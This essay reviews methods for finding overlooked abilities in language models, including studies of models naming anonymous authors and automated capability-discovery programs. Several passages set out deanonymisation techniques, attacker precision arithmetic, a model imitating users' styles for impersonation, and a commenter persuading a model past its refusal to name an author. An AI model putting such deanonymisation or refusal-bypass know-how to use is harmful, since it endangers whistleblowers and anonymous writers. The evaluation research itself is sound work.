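Evaluators make a mistake called "auxiliary oversight" when they assume that a model failed a test because it lacks the ability in question, and overlook something else that the test required. For example, Hu and Frank tested whether models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". One method showed a model both sentences and asked which was better English. The other compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second method. To answer the question in the first, a model also has to make explicit judgements about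 grammar, which is a separate skill from following the rules.

It is especially easy to underestimate models when comparing them with people. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. DeepMind's rule that people and systems must get the same instructions and examples guards against this mistake.

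Testing models and people under equal conditions doesn't always settle whether a model has an ability, because the same task may demand more of a model than of a person. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which models did badly without tools. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. Evaluators have to decide whether this extra demand is part of the ability they are testing. An obvious check is to help the models with the counting and see whether their analogies improve.

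Millière and Rathkopf call the other kind of bias "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's success because the model doesn't do the task the way people do. Their example is addition. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums couldn't really add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a model with a general method can add even if no person would use that method. A real case is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle and combine them, which is an odd way to add but works for sums it never saw in training.

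DeepMind's framework measures only what a system can do, not how, so it doesn't penalize systems for working differently from humans. But ignoring how a system works makes it harder to tell a general method from a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Private questions in varied formats help, because a shortcut is likely to fail on some of them.

Both kinds of bias concern tasks that somebody has already set. An evaluator who avoids both could still miss an unnamed skill by assuming that a list of human abilities is complete.

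### Reading human traits into models

Anthropomorphic bias, the opposite of anthropocentric bias, is attributing human qualities to a model without good evidence. Someone may be making this mistake if they conclude that a model understands people because it passed a few tests based on false-belief stories. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers often fall into anthropocentric bias because they are so keen to avoid anthropomorphic bias. Researchers readily point out that a model can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, but they seldom mention that a model can fail the test despite having that ability.

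A list of human faculties encourages anthropomorphic bias by supplying human explanations in advance. The Turn Bench winner attributes some of the models' failures to the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Claude Haiku's remark about finishing what it had started fits this explanation, but it may not describe what caused the model's choice, because the model learned from text in which people often say such things. One could test the explanation by starting the model with a half-built farm that it hadn't paid for. If it still kept building, past spending couldn't be the reason.

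The winner, *Designing Games for LLMs*, also questions the vocabulary, calling it strange to say that language models have cognitive abilities at all. It suggests that they may have a different kind of ability, which would need a new term or even a new science.

### Why start with human abilities anyway?

Until that new science exists, lists of human faculties are a reasonable place to start. Evaluators can copy decades of experiments on these faculties and compare models with people. Language models also learn mostly from human writing, and people mostly use them for human work, so many of the abilities that matter in practice will have names we already use for human abilities. The lists have already drawn attention to long-term memory and metacognition when few benchmarks covered either.

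Millière and Rathkopf defend this starting point as long as researchers don't treat it as a definition. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind", a category researchers use to decide where to start looking without fixing in advance what they must find. Whether a model has an ability should then be an empirical question. If researchers define memory by how the human brain stores things, they will conclude that models have none before running any tests. DeepMind's framework avoids this by leaving out the usual division between short-term and long-term memory, which may be specific to people, and focusing on how well a system keeps track of information over time.

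## Identifying an author from a text: a skill that users found first

Language models can often identify a stranger from a page of their prose. A list of human faculties is unlikely to include this skill, because people generally don't have it. Users noticed that the models had it while using them for other things, about three years before anyone measured it on a large scale.

### Two stories about a base model

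Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, once tried the GPT-4 base model as a writing assistant. He simulated a conversation about a piece in progress, and the simulated assistant kept naming him as the author. A fairly well-known programmer, unnamed in the story, gave the same model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two continuations, the model wrote a link to the programmer's store of drafts, and the link contained the programmer's name.

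People who experiment with base models use "truesight" to mean a model's ability to infer a surprising amount about a text's origins, such as who wrote it and why. The term is associated with Janus, a pseudonymous researcher. According to a comment on *Language Models Model Us* (2024), Janus had already demonstrated the ability with GPT-3, which could identify the famous authors an unknown writer most resembled.

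Both stories are second-hand, and people don't tell stories about the times a model guessed wrong. Janus followed them with a small test that others could repeat. Janus pasted in a forum comment, added the words "comment by", and read off the probabilities that the GPT-4 base model gave to the next word. After a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with more than 11,000 comments on the forum, the model gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92%.

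After a comment by Beth Barnes, who works on AI evaluations, the model gave her name a probability of only about 6%. But this was roughly 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after Gwern's comment on the same page. For a weaker base model with the same training cut-off, the ratio was about 4. A test that counted only the top answer would have marked both models wrong about Barnes and would not have shown this difference.

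### Why predicting the next word rewards guessing the author

Nobody trained these models to identify writers. The blog post *Truesight* argues that they learn to do so anyway, because who is writing strongly affects which words come next. In symbols,

P(next word) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far),

where the sum runs over everyone who might have written the text. A model that narrows down the author gets better predictions.

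Suppose a text is equally likely to be by a British or an American writer, and the next word is either "football" or "soccer". The British writer would use "football" 90% of the time and the American 10%. A model that ignores the author gives "football" a probability of 0.5. If the text has already used the spelling "colour", a better model might put the probability that the writer is British at 95%, and give "football" 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word. If that word is "football", the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.15. Over trillions of words, a model can lower its total penalty by picking up much finer clues than spelling.

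Evaluators at the time mostly tested chat assistants on set tasks, and none of the usual ones involved identifying who had written the question. Developers also train assistants to avoid bold guesses, because wrong ones count as hallucinations. A base model hasn't had this training, and the natural continuation of a blog post is often a byline or a link.

The choice of tasks seems to have mattered more than the training. Other forum users soon got ordinary chat models to name Gwern from the same comment, and for one user GPT-4 gave the right answer in all ten tries. So chat models had the skill too, and evaluators could have found it by asking.

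### The argument for fieldwork

In 2024 Arun Jose retold the two stories in an essay arguing for more ambitious evaluations of language models. Jose borrowed a comparison with Jane Goodall, who spent years living among wild chimpanzees and recording what they did. A controlled experiment reliably answers a narrow question, but fieldwork like Goodall's produces a lot of messy information and is more likely to turn up something nobody had thought to ask about. Jose accepts that laboratory work would probably have reached the same insights eventually, but thinks speed matters when models improve so fast. Because researchers understand so little about what models can do, Jose believes they should lean towards open exploration, including more of it with base models.

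Jose agrees that naming authors wouldn't be very useful for a takeover, but values evaluations mainly for forecasting what later models will do, and later models may reach a dangerous goal by a route that nobody is watching. An evaluator worried that AI systems will seize control might still reply that none of this matters for safety, and that it seems more urgent to test whether they can break into accounts, deceive people by email or train other models.

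Jose's example is phishing, or tricking people into giving away access. Evaluators already test whether a model can research a target and build a fake website. A model might instead use someone's public writing to identify their private account, then use what it finds there to win their trust. Evaluators could write a good test for that too once someone thought of it, but Jose thinks they are much worse at coming up with the idea.

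Another objection is that truesight isn't impressive, since it is to be expected from a system trained on text. Jose answers that it looks obvious in hindsight, but it surprised many people who had spent time thinking about models' abilities.

The argument about forecasting is strong. The comparison with Goodall is less convincing, because wild chimpanzees act whether or not anyone is watching, while a base model does nothing until somebody types a prompt. Even the freest exploration therefore covers only what people think to type. Field notes alone also don't show how often a model succeeds.

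### Measuring traits

Academics had begun measuring a related ability before Jose's essay. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal details such as location, occupation and income from what people write online. The United Nations University's *Privacy-Invasive Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models Uncovered* gives an example in which GPT-4 inferred from a single line that the writer lived in Melbourne.

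*Language Models Model Us* tested GPT-3.5 on dating profile essays of about 300 words each, whose writers had stated their own traits. The model had to choose each trait from fixed options. The middle column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Trait | Most common answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
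| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

The study had dropped profiles containing words that indicated the author's gender, so the model didn't rely on those words to infer it. The profiles dated from 2012 and could have been in the training data, but the model also got gender right 80% of the time on student essays that were too recent to have been included.

The last row shows why base rates matter. An accuracy of 67% might sound respectable, but answering "straight" every time would have been right 93% of the time. Even so, GPT-3.5 seems to have had some information about sexuality. When the study rescaled the model's probabilities to fit the actual frequencies, its Brier score fell from 0.42 to 0.18, better than the 0.29 for someone who knew only the frequencies. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2.)

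For named authors, there was little beyond rough estimates. One researcher had tested GPT-3 on new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. After roughly correcting for tweets that gave away the author's name or employer, the researcher's best guess was that GPT-3 identified the author about 10% of the time.

*Truesight* describes most of the evidence as still anecdotal and proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, which nobody had built when the post appeared. It would follow the checklist from Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks and score several abilities separately, including inferring traits and picking the author from a list. Testers would mask names and places, or have another model paraphrase the text, to see how much of the skill remains. They would also compare public authors with private ones whose writing had never been in any training data, and compare the models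 with people and with older statistical methods. These controls are sensible, but the proposal leaves out naming an author without a list of candidates, which is the ability that first surprised people.

### A journalist's private test

The journalist Kelsey Piper had been giving unpublished drafts to each new model and asking who wrote them. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author from 125 words of a political column, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Opus 4.7 also identified Piper from a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. A friend repeated the tests on another computer and got the same answer.

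This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that always answered "Kelsey Piper" would have passed. One reader suggested that Opus 4.7 had learned that Piper is the sort of person who plays this guessing game. Piper also tried texts by friends who publish little, and Opus 4.7 failed to identify the writers. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it named two other members, one of them Piper. This could mean that friends write alike, as Piper thinks, or that Opus 4.7 often guesses Piper.

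Replications by other people help more. Stevens (2026) got the same result in *Claude knows who you are*, despite being a self-described very minor internet personality. When asked directly, Claude claimed to know nothing about Stevens.

The next version, Opus 4.8, seemed to have lost the skill, but the most likely explanation is that later training changed how the model responds to such requests and left the underlying knowledge in place. The follow-up post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Opus 4.8 refused much more often and never named Stevens. A commenter needed four rounds of persuasion to get a guess from Opus 4.8, and its first twenty names did not include the commenter, whereas Opus 4.7 had answered correctly at once. But Opus 4.8 had earlier answered correctly when the same commenter gave it a different text.

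### From five candidates to everybody

The difficulty of naming an author depends heavily on the number of candidates. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models just the title and abstract of a scientific paper and only five candidates, the real author and four experts in the same field. The open model Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers who judged five papers each.

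The model did about twice as well as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement, but that compares the model with the researchers, who did worse than chance and so are a poor baseline.

The models could also narrow the five candidates to a shortlist. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist included the real author 84% of the time and had 1.8 names on average. With the closest experts that Gloire and Mitra could find, the figures were 51% and 2.8 names. Random shortlists of that average size would include the author 56% of the time, so in this version the models seem to have recognised only the topic.

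In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent with web search to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News. These users had all linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers first used a language model to remove the direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%). About 90% of the names it gave were right, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers point out that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who are hiding.

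An attacker also faces a base-rate problem, because the person behind an account may not be among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues write the share of correct identifications as

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Here *π* is the fraction of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. For those accounts, *T* is how often the attacker names the right person and *W* is how often the attacker names the wrong one. *F* is how often the attacker names somebody when the owner isn't among the candidates. For an attacker with *T* = 50%, *W* = 3% and *F* = 5%, precision is 94% if every owner is among the candidates. If only one in a hundred is, precision drops to 9%, so about ten of every eleven names would be wrong.

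Attackers can raise precision by acting only on their most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two halves and tried to match them. They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still find 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision. That would require *F* to be about one in a million, but they had only 5,000 accounts without a match from which to estimate it. The precision estimate must therefore rest on seeing no false alarms in that sample, and the true precision could be far lower. Their results for accounts with a match are much more reliable.

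### The level in November 2026

The largest study so far, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no candidates to choose from and no web search. The main test used 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published these reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models can't have memorised them. Hal Daumé III, who had helped run the conference, did this test alone so that none of the other researchers saw the reviews.

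Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Choosing at random from the list of reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the model didn't have the list.

The same study tested whether models could tell AI-written prose from human prose, and which company's model had written an AI text.

| Model | Human or AI prose | Company behind an AI text | Reviewer's name |
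|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94% | 60% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 23% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71% | 11% | 5% |

A model mostly identifies people whose writing was probably common in its training data. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for users with over 500 posts and comments in that forum during the past year, and 2% for those with none. It named every fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of those without a profile there. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 in advance to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer. It then named none of the reviewers it had rated 0 and 76% of those it had rated 3. Answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time, so an attacker who used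 only those answers would seldom be wrong.

Piper thinks models pick up tiny habits of style and then invent reasons for their guesses, since their explanations were often nonsense. Experiments that change the text are better evidence, and they suggest that content matters at least as much as style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords about a new research paper and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named at least one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and to 76% when it saw the whole text and had to say who wrote it. The comparison included only 34 papers.

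When another model paraphrased papers to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy at naming the author fell only from 35% to 31%. Paraphrasing protected reviewers more, reducing the accuracy of the two models tested from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private reviews.

These results also strengthen Jose's reply about safety. Opus 5.5 wrote two imitations in the style of each Reddit account that it knew well and could identify. For 45% of these accounts, it later attributed at least one of the imitations to the account it had imitated. People might be harder to fool, but impersonating somebody's friend is a common way to win their trust. The more immediate danger is to whistleblowers and others who depend on writing anonymously.

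### Old skills under a new name

Truesight falls within stylometry, a field in which scholars have long worked out authorship from style. In 1963, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a statistical study of the disputed Federalist Papers, political essays from the 1780s that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison could have written. Stylometry has its own benchmarks and competitions, so identifying an author was already a named skill, but the usual tests of language models left it out.

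Stylometry covers only part of what these models do. A stylometrist normally compares a text with samples from a short list of suspects and tries to exclude the influence of its topic. A language model works from memory, without a list, and uses the topic as evidence. Detectives and well-read editors do this too, on a smaller scale. Lermen and colleagues say their agents use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the cost.

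Existing concepts therefore describe the skill well enough, so it fails one of the two conditions for a new kind of skill. The evidence is mixed on the other condition, which concerns whether scores on named skills predict which models have it. Across 61 models, general capability correlated at 0.94 with accuracy at judging whether people or AI had produced a text's prose and ideas. But the four best models in the table are almost equal at recognising AI prose, while their scores at naming reviewers range from 22% to 55%. Differences in training data could explain that range without any separate ability. Truesight is best described as a known skill at an unexpected level, with a breadth no person could match.

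A model can know an author's name and decline to give it, which makes the skill harder to measure. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the programming interface. Because prompting gives only a lower bound on the skill, Gwern proposes in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* to examine a model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders instead.

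Users also pointed out that models can work out where a photograph was taken. Gwern's *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* lists a report calling this a "shockingly impressive capability" of GPT-4.5, and several tests from 2025 based on GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level pictures. In one, OpenAI's o3 beat a master-level player even when the image files contained false location data. Jay and colleagues published a formal evaluation the same year. Here too, the skill was already known, because the game had expert players, but the models' level was unexpected. The privacy risk is similar to that of identifying authors. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* describes people posting cropped pictures of London streets and asking where they are, some of whom may be stalkers.

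Users were well placed to find both skills because they could check the answers immediately. Writers know which texts they wrote, and photographers know where they took their photos. If a model inferred something its user couldn't verify, the user would probably assume it was a hallucination.

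## Automated Capability Discovery: one model invents tests for another

Waiting for users to notice such skills is slow, and most users only get a model after its release. Another option is to have a second model test the first. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a program called ACD, in which one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks and another, the "subject", attempts them. The same model can play both parts. Lu and colleagues hope to catch "unknown unknowns", things that benchmark writers don't think to include.

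### Searching for novelty

ACD comes from research on open-ended search, which looks for new and varied things instead of pursuing a fixed goal. The best-known method is novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed around 2010. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends near the exit. Robots kept getting stuck in the dead ends when the program selected those that finished closer to the exit, but it solved the maze far more often when it selected those that finished somewhere no earlier robot had, regardless of where the exit was. This approach suits exploratory evaluation because nobody can measure progress towards a skill they haven't thought of.

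Tasks are harder to compare than positions in a maze. A program could produce "new" tasks forever by asking a model to reverse one sentence after another. Lu and colleagues therefore ask a language model whether each task is "interestingly new". They assume that models have learned from human writing what people find interesting.

### How ACD works

1. **Archive.** The program keeps every accepted task in an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round it shows the scientist the code of one earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of some others.
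2. **Proposal.** The scientist writes a "task family" in Python. This contains two versions of a task, the instructions for the subject, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The scientist also has to fill in a name, a description, the capability being measured and a difficulty from 1 to 5.
3. **Self-reflection.** The subject tries the draft. The scientist looks at the result and checks for bugs, unclear instructions and ways to pass by accident. It has up to five rounds to revise the task, and the program keeps only tasks that the scientist marks as finished.
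4. **Novelty filter.** The program converts a description of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together. It finds the five nearest tasks in the archive and asks GPT-4o whether the new one is interestingly new. The description includes whether the subject succeeded, so an odd failure on a familiar kind of task can count as new.
5. **Test.** The subject reasons step by step and gets five attempts. If it succeeds on at least 60% of them, the program records a "discovered capability", and otherwise a "failure mode".

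Code can score tasks that have one right answer. For a short story or a contract, the scoring function calls GPT-4o as a judge, which reads the instructions and the answer and replies yes or no. Lu and colleagues defend this by arguing that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

In one task from the main run, GPT-4o, as the scientist, wrote a puzzle that starts with 5 and then says to add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. The right answer is 12, since 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 − 4 = 12. A scoring function only has to carry out the same three operations and compare the result with the subject's answer. The filter classified the puzzle as interestingly new. GPT-4o, as the subject, answered 10, and the puzzle went into the archive as a failure.

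That result is surprising because GPT-4o could normally do much harder sums. But it is a failure rather than a skill, and "multi-step arithmetic" describes it well.

### The GPT-4o run

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject for 5,000 rounds. The program kept 1,330 tasks, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 25 groups, and GPT-4o labeled each group. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents per task kept. Lu and colleagues give a figure of about 10 cents per task created, which is the cost of one round.

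The table gives some of the groups, with the subject's success rate according to the automated scoring.

| Group | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |
| Puzzles in logic, language and geometry | 104 | 70.2% |
| Spatial manipulation and navigation | 51 | 74.5% |
| Musical composition and notation | 72 | 86.1% |
| Scientific reasoning and experiment design | 69 | 98.6% |
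| Dialogue and emotional intelligence | 61 | 100% |
| Legal interpretation and drafting | 41 | 100% |
| Recipes | 32 | 100% |

GPT-4o did worst in areas where answers tend to be plainly right or wrong. It got perfect marks in areas where answers are mostly prose, which another copy of GPT-4o probably judged. It may have been better at contracts than at puzzles, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

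### How reliable was the scoring?

Lu and colleagues paid people who had used language models to review the tasks and answers. The reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o had succeeded, so their judgments can be compared with the automated scores.

| | Automated score: success | Automated score: failure |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 72.2% | 6.4% |
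| People: failure | 17.0% | 4.5% |

To summarise the agreement, Lu and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines how many of the reported successes are real with how many of the real ones the scorer reports:

F1 = 2 × 72.2 / (2 × 72.2 + 17.0 + 6.4) ≈ 0.86.

They call this quite high. But F1 ignores the bottom right cell of the table, so it says little when most answers are successes. A scorer that reported success every time, without reading anything, would get

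F1 = 2 × 78.6 / (2 × 78.6 + 21.5) ≈ 0.88.

People judged 21.5% of the answers to be failures, but the automated scoring caught only about a fifth of those, or 4.5% of all answers. When it did report a failure, people agreed only 41% of the time, so most of the "failure modes" in the archive may be tasks that GPT-4o solved. One example in the paper asks for the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. GPT-4o correctly gave 1 and −2.5, but the automated scoring marked it wrong.

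The human judges could also be wrong. They were paid 25 cents per task and had at most two minutes for each, which isn't long enough to check a difficult proof. Agreement was lowest on the tasks they rated "very difficult". As difficulty increased, the success rate fell steeply according to the human judges but hardly changed according to the automated one. This discrepancy is a serious problem for a method meant to find unexpected abilities, because success on a very difficult task is the most interesting result it could report.

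### Surprising successes and failures

Lu and colleagues also wanted the program to pick out the surprising results, but this didn't work. The paid participants found about 37% of the results surprising, which is too many to be useful. When asked to predict what people would find surprising, the model flagged trivial successes and missed odd failures. The researchers eventually chose the examples by hand.

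Several of their choices don't hold up when one works through them.

- **The riddle.** GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle about five houses whose owners have different pets and drinks. Lu and colleagues call it a new variant with 17 clues, which they couldn't find online, and take it as evidence of unexpectedly strong reasoning. But the first two clues only describe the set-up, and the last two are the last two of a well-known 15-clue version. The answers are also the usual ones. The appendix has another variant, which is nearly word for word the puzzle that *Life International* printed in 1962. GPT-4o may simply have remembered both.
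- **The pyramid.** Given an object's front, side and top views in words, GPT-4o had to describe the object. It described a square pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5. A plain pyramid can't have two heights, and the side view shows a rectangle with a triangle on top, so there must be a block underneath. The paper presents this answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.
- **The fox and the dog.** The instructions were to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o's answer still had "Dog" in it, which the paper counts as a failure. But after the second step the sentence contains "Dog" and no longer "dog", so a program that followed the steps literally would give exactly GPT-4o's answer.
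- **The colour cipher.** In another run, GPT-4o had to build a cipher out of ten colour words and used ten animals instead. The paper says it ignored the instructions. Yet the encoded message is correct for the animal key, letter by letter. Each task family has two versions, and the appendix pairs at least one other answer with the wrong version: the instructions ask for a sentence in the invented language Lojban, and the answer discusses a different one, Ithkuil. The animals were probably a correct answer to a version about animals.

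Some failures do look genuine. GPT-4o had to give the next three symbols in the pattern #-##--###--- and wrote eight, starting with the wrong one. Smaller models failed more dramatically. Llama3-8B, working on a version of the house puzzle, kept going back over who smoked which brand until it ran out of tokens.

None of this is unusual for a first attempt, and Lu and colleagues published all their logs, so anyone can check the results. It suggests that the weak point in automated discovery is deciding which results are real, since tasks are now easy to produce.

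### Did the program discover capabilities?

In the paper's February 2025 abstract, Lu and colleagues claimed that ACD "automatically reveals thousands of capabilities". They later revised the abstract to say that ACD generates thousands of distinct tasks, which cluster into dozens of broader capability areas. The revision is an improvement because different tasks can require the same skill. For example, most people would say that writing a riddle about gravity takes the same skill as writing one about magnetism.

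The broader areas are hardly discoveries either. All 25 labels from the GPT-4o run are familiar, such as poetry, humour, code and contracts. This is partly because GPT-4o wrote the labels. But much earlier in the process, the scientist also has to fill in "capability being measured" before a task can enter the archive, so it can only propose a test for something it can describe.

An unnamed skill could still get in by accident under the wrong name, and the clustering would make it hard to notice. The researchers set the minimum group size at 16 tasks, so a rarer kind of task can't have its own group. Their algorithm normally leaves some items unassigned, yet the 25 groups include all 1,330 tasks. The leftovers may therefore be in the largest group, which has 185 tasks and the vague label "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning". That group is probably the best place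 to start looking for unnamed skills.

A map of a model's abilities should also change when the model does. When Lu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the scientist and replaced the subject with the much weaker Llama3-8B, the success rates changed a lot, but the categories were similar. When they kept GPT-4o as the subject and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist, the program kept 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Nine of the groups have "quantum" in their labels, including "Quantum-inspired music composition and cognitive modeling". These labels seem to reflect what Claude tended to write about more than what GPT-4o could do, and treating quantum-inspired music as a separate ability would be a clear case of the jangle fallacy.

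The same applies to a result that Lu and colleagues consider encouraging. Three shorter runs with different random seeds produced similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues describe as a stable "capability signature" of the subject. The similarity could equally come from the scientist model, which had the same tendencies in each run.

ACD probably could not have found that models can identify authors. The scientist model might well think of the task, but the program forbids it to use the internet or read files, so it would have no unpublished text by a real person whose author it knew, and could only quote famous writers.

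Lu and colleagues answer some of these objections well. They recommend ACD as a supplement to existing tests. They suggest using several scientists, since each one explores differently, and they expect stronger models to make better scientists. They also point out that Llama3-8B's failures were new to the GPT-4o scientist, whose training data ended before Llama3-8B came out, although they accept that people already knew small models failed in such ways. A scientist doesn't always need to be able to solve its own tasks. For example, it is easy to write code that checks whether two large numbers multiply to give a third, but much harder to find those two numbers. A subject could therefore show an ability the scientist lacks, at least on tasks that code can check.

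Automated Capability Discovery is most convincing as an easy way to produce varied test items. If the scoring is good enough, it can also show that a model is unexpectedly good or bad at a known skill, but it gives no evidence of a new kind of skill.

### Choosing what to test next

Since the scientist model names the capabilities anyway, it could write the whole list at the start, and the evaluation could then use that list efficiently. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) does this for mathematics. Its scientist model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided the subject into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations, and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them.

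Testing every capability is expensive, so the method, called ACE, tries to predict some of the scores.

1. It turns the description of each capability into an embedding and compresses this to a few dimensions, so that similar capabilities are neighbours on a map.
2. It tests the subject on a couple of capabilities chosen at random.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores. This is a statistical method that draws a smooth surface through the known points and estimates how uncertain the surface is everywhere else.
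4. It tests the capability that would be most informative, updates the surface and repeats.

In the simplest version of step 4, the next capability is the one with the largest variance:

next = argmax<sub>z</sub> Var[*f*(*z*)],

where *z* is a position on the map and *f*(*z*) is the score there. Suppose the subject scored 95% on linear equations and 93% on factoring. The method would predict about 94% for quadratic equations with little uncertainty and go off to test differential equations, where it has no nearby scores.

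Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini were both strong throughout, but the detailed scores show that o3-mini did slightly better in areas such as geometry and probability, and Claude in linear algebra and differential equations.

ACE is more limited than ACD at finding overlooked skills because it chooses from a fixed list of named capabilities. It also assumes that capabilities with similar descriptions have similar scores. That is usually true, but it can fail for people with lifelong face blindness. A text embedding would presumably put "recognising faces" close to "recognising objects". If someone with face blindness did well on objects, ACE would predict that they were good with faces too, report little uncertainty, and test something else.

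### Evolving tasks and models together

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extended ACD by changing the models being tested along with the tasks. Its system, AC/DC, starts with several fine-tuned versions of one base model. It creates new models by averaging the changes that fine-tuning made in two existing models and adding some random variation. Meanwhile, a scientist model rewrites the tasks, making them harder when most models pass and easier when most fail.

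To decide which models to keep, the system gives each one a "skill vector", a row of ones and zeros showing which tasks it solved. Suppose there are five tasks and the best model's row is 1 1 1 1 0. A model with 1 1 1 0 0 adds no new skills, because the best model already solves the same three tasks. A model with 0 0 0 1 1 solves fewer tasks, but it solves the fifth, which the best model can't. The system tends to keep models like this, whose rows differ a lot from those of better models.

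This is an advance in finding unnamed skills because the comparison uses only the pattern of successes. The system can therefore preserve an unusual ability even if the scientist has mislabelled every task that needs it. Three expert reviewers considered 37.8% of a sample of its tasks creative and judged 68.9% to be unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10.2% of actual benchmark questions. But the sample had only 47 tasks, and an unusual task may still need only ordinary skills.

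The resulting models are less impressive. Dai and colleagues measure "coverage", the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group gets right. Groups of eight evolved models averaged 3 percentage points more than GPT-4o, but they had eight chances to answer and GPT-4o had one. When each group had to settle on a single answer, it did 7 points worse. The groups' coverage was 2 points higher than that of one ordinary model answering eight times.

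Dai and colleagues also show three benchmark questions that only their evolved models solved, as evidence of new capabilities. One is a physics question from GPQA. The test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and most of the other models' answers were too long. The evolved models had a 512-token limit throughout development, which favoured models that gave short answers. Brevity is useful, but a longer limit might have let the other models succeed too, so the result looks more like an elicitation problem than a new skill in physics.

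AC/DC also deletes tasks that no model can solve. This makes sense when the aim is to evolve better models, since many of those tasks are probably broken, but an evaluator might want to keep them and try them on the next generation of models. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that using one fixed scientist model limits what the system can explore, and they propose letting the evolved models write tasks.

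### How much is still unseen?

A search like this has no natural stopping point. After 5,000 rounds of ACD, about 20% of the scientist model's proposals still passed the novelty filter, and Lu and colleagues concluded that they hadn't fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities.

Statisticians have a method for a closely related problem. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 moths, and 120 species turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is

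P(new) ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> / *n* = 120 / 1,000 = 12%,

where *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species seen once and *n* is the number of moths.

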